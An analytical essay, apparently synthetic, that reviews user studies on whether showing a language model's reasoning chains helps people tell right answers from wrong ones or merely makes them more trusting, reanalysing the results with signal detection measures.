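Most people read a chain to decide whether to believe the answer, not to find a faulty step. A chain helps them if it leads them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but if it leads them to accept more of both, it is merely persuasive. Palta and colleagues' raters gave plausibility ratings that depended on which side GPT-4o had argued, which is some reason to worry that chains are merely persuasive.

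### An explanation that can be wrong

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowd workers to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles, with the aim of fooling readers, and half were false. The workers formed five groups of 16, and each person judged 20 claims. One group saw only the claims. The others also saw one of the following:

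- ten Wikipedia passages found by a search program
- ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation
- two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false
- the passages and the ordinary explanation together

People who saw only the claims were right 59% of the time. Passages raised this to 73% and explanations to 74%, and people with explanations needed about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, judged 78% of the claims correctly, so people who read its explanations did slightly worse than if they had always copied its verdict.

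The table splits the results by whether ChatGPT's ordinary explanation reached the right verdict.

| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments on both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When the explanation was wrong, people did worse than they would have by guessing. They often wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones.

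When people rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason (40.7%) was that it contradicted its own verdict. One claim said, in jokey language, that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and is buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false but then wrote that Hughes died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and is buried in the Bronx, a contradiction that a reader can notice without knowing anything about Hughes.

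This kind of check fails when the false facts fit the verdict. Another claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in all-time wins. ChatGPT repeated that he ranks third when asked to argue that the claim was true, but correctly wrote that he ranks fifth when asked to argue that it was false. People who saw both arguments had two confident statements and no records to check them against, and some chose the wrong one.

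### Willingness to accept and ability to discriminate

Accuracy depends on how willing a person is to accept answers and on how well they can tell right answers from wrong ones. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, measures the two separately. If *H* is the share of right answers that a person accepts and *F* is the share of wrong answers that they accept, the formulas, as given in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), are

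d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −½ × (z(*H*) + z(*F*))

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The first score, d′, measures discrimination and is 0 if the person accepts right and wrong answers equally often. The second, c, measures caution and is negative if the person leans towards accepting.

Suppose a reader who sees no chain accepts 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. The table shows how two kinds of chain might change those rates.

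| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c | Correct verdicts out of 100 if 50 answers are right | Correct verdicts out of 100 if 90 answers are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chain | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Persuasive chain | 80% | 63% | 0.51 | −0.59 | 59 | 76 |
| Informative chain | 75% | 25% | 1.35 | 0 | 75 | 75 |

Persuasive chains make the reader accept more answers, both right and wrong, without changing d′. When half of the answers are right, this doesn't make the reader more accurate. When 90 out of 100 are right, the reader of persuasive chains gives as many correct verdicts as the reader of informative ones, because most answers should be accepted. But they would also accept about six of the ten wrong answers, compared with two or three for the reader of informative chains. So if people become more accurate after reading a good model's chains,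 they may only have become more trusting.

Si and colleagues' study allowed only two verdicts, so people who saw ChatGPT's explanations and were right 35% of the time when it was wrong must have agreed with it the other 65%. With *H* = 87% and *F* = 65%, their d′ is 0.74. People who saw only the claims agreed with ChatGPT's unseen verdict 61% of the time when it was right and 51% when it was wrong, a d′ of 0.25. The explanations seem to have helped people tell right verdicts from wrong ones, but they also made people much more willing to agree with ChatGPT.

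The group that saw arguments on both sides had a d′ of 0.76, practically the same as the group that saw the ordinary explanation. They agreed less often with ChatGPT's wrong verdicts (44% instead of 65%), but also with its right ones (73% instead of 87%). Si and colleagues correctly describe this as a reduction in over-reliance, but it looks more like general scepticism than better judgment. The group that saw passages had a d′ of 0.91, but with 16 people per group, all of these scores are too rough for me to rank the passages above the explanations.

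Which display makes people most accurate therefore depends on how often the model is right. At the rates in the results table, people shown explanations would be more accurate than people shown passages if ChatGPT were right more than about 70% of the time, and less accurate otherwise.

### Exam questions that readers can't solve

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied people judging answers they couldn't easily check. DeepSeek-R1 had answered maths, physics and chemistry problems from a demanding entrance exam for engineering colleges in India. The participants had finished secondary school but had no specialist training. Each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

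Each of the five groups had 25 people. The one-sided argument was a short text in which another model, DeepSeek-V3, explained why the answer was correct. The two-sided version gave reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might not. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying the formulas to the published percentages.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
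|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Summary of the chain | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Full chain | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |

Palod and colleagues write in their abstract that chains and one-sided arguments made people accept more answers, whether or not they were correct. This is roughly true of the one-sided argument, although it raised acceptance of right answers much more than of wrong ones. But the claim doesn't hold for the full chain, which raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged.

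The abstract also says that only the two-sided arguments improved discrimination, but discrimination measured by d′ was at least as good with the full chain. People given two-sided arguments were more cautious than people given the full chain, so they accepted fewer wrong answers and fewer right ones. Because of this caution, someone who would lose a lot by acting on a wrong answer should prefer the two-sided arguments, even though they didn't make people better judges than the full chain did.

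Palod and colleagues measure false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Even on this measure, people did worst with no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 40.9% for two-sided arguments, 41.9% for the full chain and about 44% for the other two displays.

None of these comparisons is very secure, because each group judged only about 100 right and 100 wrong answers. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was 21 points with the full chain and 6 points with the answer alone, but chance could easily produce that 15-point difference in samples this small. The study therefore doesn't establish that chains help, and it gives little support to the claim that they only persuade.

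After each judgment, participants also said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Their responses are better evidence of persuasion, and the published percentages are detailed enough to recover the counts for the full-chain group.

| Did the chain help? | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 |
| No | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 |

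When people felt that the chain had helped them, they accepted nearly every answer, right or wrong, so this feeling was a very poor sign that the answer was right. When they didn't feel helped, they rejected most answers, especially the wrong ones. However, participants reported whether the chain had helped them after they had judged the answer, so some may have called a chain helpful because they had already decided to believe the answer.

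The two-sided arguments could also contain clues to the right answer. For one correctly solved integral, the case against the answer listed possible mistakes, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but didn't identify any in the solution. A reader who can't do the integral might still notice that the objections are all hypothetical. Similarly, Si and colleagues found that ChatGPT, when asked to argue for the wrong side, sometimes argued for the right one instead. In 26.9% of the cases they analysed, people decided by noticing that both arguments reached the same answer. If better models can argue well for any answer, readers will lose these clues.

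### More trust, no better scores

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) studied people who use a chain to solve a problem rather than just to judge an answer. Their 559 participants answered ten questions in the style of the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, and had to consult a chatbot at least once on each. One group saw only the chatbot's answer, another saw the answer with a short summary of the reasoning, and a third saw the full chain first and had to press a button to see the answer. The researchers chose questions on which the chatbots scored five out of ten, so a participant who copied every answer would also score five.

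| | Answer only | Summary | Full chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 187 | 189 | 183 |
| Questions answered correctly | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the chatbot (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Interest and enjoyment (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

Summaries made people trust and enjoy the chatbot more, but had no measurable effect on their scores. Full chains had similar effects on trust and enjoyment, and people who saw them scored about half a standard deviation lower than people who saw only the answer (d = −0.54).

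Every group overestimated its performance, and the full-chain group did so most. Its estimates were almost identical to the answer-only group's, so it overestimated more because people did worse without noticing, not because full chains made them think they had done better. People's confidence in single answers was also a poor guide to whether they were right. On a 100-point scale, it was only about 5 to 7 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

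The cause of the low scores is unclear. The full-chain group used a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, because GPT-5, which the other groups used, doesn't show its full chains. The two models scored the same on the ten questions, but one may have given less clear explanations or handled follow-up questions worse. Hiding the answer behind a button could also have affected the scores. The comparison between summaries and bare answers is easier to interpret, because both groups used GPT-5 and saw the answer straight away.

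Fernandes and colleagues also tested why people overestimated themselves. Participants who enjoyed the chatbot more overestimated themselves more, even after controlling for trust. Trust had no clear effect after controlling for enjoyment. The researchers suggest that reasoning that reads smoothly makes people feel competent. That seems plausible, but participants rated their enjoyment after the test, so those who thought they had done well may have enjoyed the chatbot more for that reason.

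Participants in the study by Lim and colleagues likewise said they would rely more on a plain chain (4.04 out of 5) than on a direct answer (3.32). Every answer in that part of the study was right, so the extra trust did no harm, but the ratings don't show whether a chain would also have raised participants' trust in a wrong answer.

### A flawed chain for a right answer

A chain can also put people off an answer they should accept. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people a chatbot's answers to six simple factual questions, three with a correct chain and three with a flawed one. Some chains ended with a sentence in which the chatbot said it was certain or hesitant about its reasoning.

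People accepted 94% of the answers with correct chains and 86% of those with flawed chains. The second figure isn't necessarily the rate at which people fall for bad reasoning, because a flawed chain can lead to a correct answer. In the example that Sun and colleagues print, the question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and the answer is no in both versions. The flawed chain says that Miami is in California, then that it lies on the Atlantic, and concludes that it isn't on the West Coast. The right decision is to accept this answer despite the flawed chain.

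If the other questions followed the same pattern, the study measured only how often people accept right answers (*H*), so it can't show how often a good-looking chain leads them to accept wrong ones. It does show that people react to errors in a chain, and several participants said that a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer made them wary.

The sentence about certainty affected acceptance slightly more than the planted flaw did. People accepted 96% of answers with a sentence expressing certainty, 91% with no such sentence and 84% with one expressing hesitancy. The sentence was unrelated to whether the chain was sound. Acceptance did not differ significantly by whether the chain appeared at once, after a delay or only when the participant clicked a button.

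### Missing steps and moral verdicts

The 800 workers in *Critical or Compliant?* mostly overlooked missing steps but noticed about two thirds of the contradictions and invented details. They also rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the model's moral verdict and whether they would trust the model to make similar judgments.

Average agreement was 4.21 for clean chains and fell only to 4.00 when a step was missing, but to 3.52 for contradictions and 3.38 for invented details. People who missed a planted error of any kind averaged 4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust, almost the same as people who read a clean chain (4.21 and 3.23). People who flagged an error averaged 3.30 and 1.99. Among people whose chain lacked a step, 27.5% missed the error and rated their agreement or trust at 5 or higher, compared with 14.5% for contradictions and 13.0% for invented details.

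Missing steps may also be the most common problem in practice. The researchers had GPT-5.2 classify the faults in unaltered chains from six models, and omissions were the largest category for every model. As with the planted omissions, though, some of the missing steps may have been too obvious to need stating.

The study also varied the wording of the chains, from hedged ("might", "perhaps") to confident ("definitely", "without doubt").

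| Wording | Chains flagged | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Confident wording made people flag fewer chains, but it didn't make them trust the model more. The flagging rates seem to include chains without errors, since workers flagged about 58% of the flawed ones on average. Some of the drop could therefore be fewer false alarms. The researchers report that the effect was strongest for missing steps, so people probably missed more real errors too.

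Sun and colleagues found that a statement of certainty raised trust, while *Critical or Compliant?* found no such effect from confident wording. This may be because Sun and colleagues' participants each saw certain, hesitant and neutral versions and could compare them, whereas each worker in *Critical or Compliant?* saw a single chain. An explicit "I am certain" is also harder to overlook than a few adverbs.

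### Does the chain persuade people, or does the verdict?

Of these studies, only *Critical or Compliant?* varied the answer separately from the quality of the chain. Half of the stimuli gave the verdict that the dataset's annotators had agreed on for the scenario, and half gave the opposite one. A "right" verdict here is only one that matches the annotators' verdict.

| Chain | Flagged, right verdict | Flagged, wrong verdict | Agreement, right verdict | Agreement, wrong verdict |
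|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% | 5.86 | 2.54 |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% | 5.15 | 2.81 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 4.62 | 2.45 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 4.68 | 2.07 |

Workers flagged far more chains when the verdict was wrong, including clean ones, but the difference in how often they flagged flawed and clean chains hardly changed. They flagged chains with contradictions 51 points more often than clean chains when the verdict was right and 55 points more often when it was wrong. For chains with missing steps, the difference was 27 points when the verdict was right and 21 when it was wrong. A wrong verdict apparently made people more suspicious of every chain without making them much better at identifying flawed ones.

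Some of that suspicion was reasonable, because if a chain ends in a moral judgment that seems plainly wrong, a reader can infer that the reasoning contains an error, even if they can't say where. It is more dangerous to infer that the reasoning is sound because the verdict is right. When the verdict was right, nearly half of the workers let a contradiction pass.

The agreement ratings suggest that the chains did little to change people's minds. Average agreement was only 2.54 out of 7 when a clean chain supported a wrong verdict, compared with 4.62 when a chain containing a contradiction supported a right one. People seem to have judged the verdict by their own moral views and then judged the chain partly by the verdict. However, no group saw a verdict without a chain, so agreement with the wrong verdicts may have been even lower without the clean chains.

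This is quite different from the exam questions, where people had few views of their own and accepted about half of the wrong answers whatever they were shown. The risk of persuasion is probably greatest for readers who have no opinion about the answer and no way to form one, and these readers also need a chain the most.

### When a chain helps

The best argument for showing a chain is that readers can check almost nothing in a bare answer. Nobody could have caught ChatGPT's mistake about Hughes from the word "false" alone. In Palod and colleagues' study, people who said they couldn't solve a problem judged 58.9% of answers correctly with the full chain and 46.7% with only the answer. People who said they knew the solution immediately judged 63.6% correctly with the full chain and 80.0% with only the answer, but few participants were this confident and the difference may be due to chance.

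A chain may also help people who have already thought about the question. In Fernandes and colleagues' study, about a fifth of the full-chain group and more than a quarter of the summary group said they worked out their own answer and compared it with the chatbot's. One participant wrote that they checked the model's reasoning whenever they disagreed, and kept their own answer if the reasoning didn't persuade them. A larger share of the full-chain group (35.3%) than of the summary group (27.5%) mainly took the chatbot's answers.

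Fernandes and colleagues recommend that chatbots ask for the user's reasoning before showing their own. Their full-chain display was a weak version of this, because it hid the answer to encourage people to think first. The group that saw this display did worst, but nobody had to commit to an answer before reading the chain. A fair test would compare a group that had to commit first with a group that didn't, using the same model for both.

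Readers with access to sources can check facts as well as consistency. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people check a model's answers against a document. People relied on the answers more when they were given a language model's explanation than when they had only the document, and less when they were given a list of relevant passages. Those given the passages tended to reject answers that they should have accepted.

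Si and colleagues' last group had both an explanation and the passages behind it. When these people overruled a wrong explanation, they did so because of something in the passages 63.5% of the time, and because the explanation contradicted itself only 15.9% of the time. They clearly read the sources, since they took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than people who had only the passages. Even so, when ChatGPT was wrong, they agreed with it 57% of the time, compared with 46% for the passages-only group, who never saw ChatGPT's verdicts. With groups of 16, that difference may be partly luck, but there is no sign that adding the explanation helped people catch ChatGPT's mistakes.
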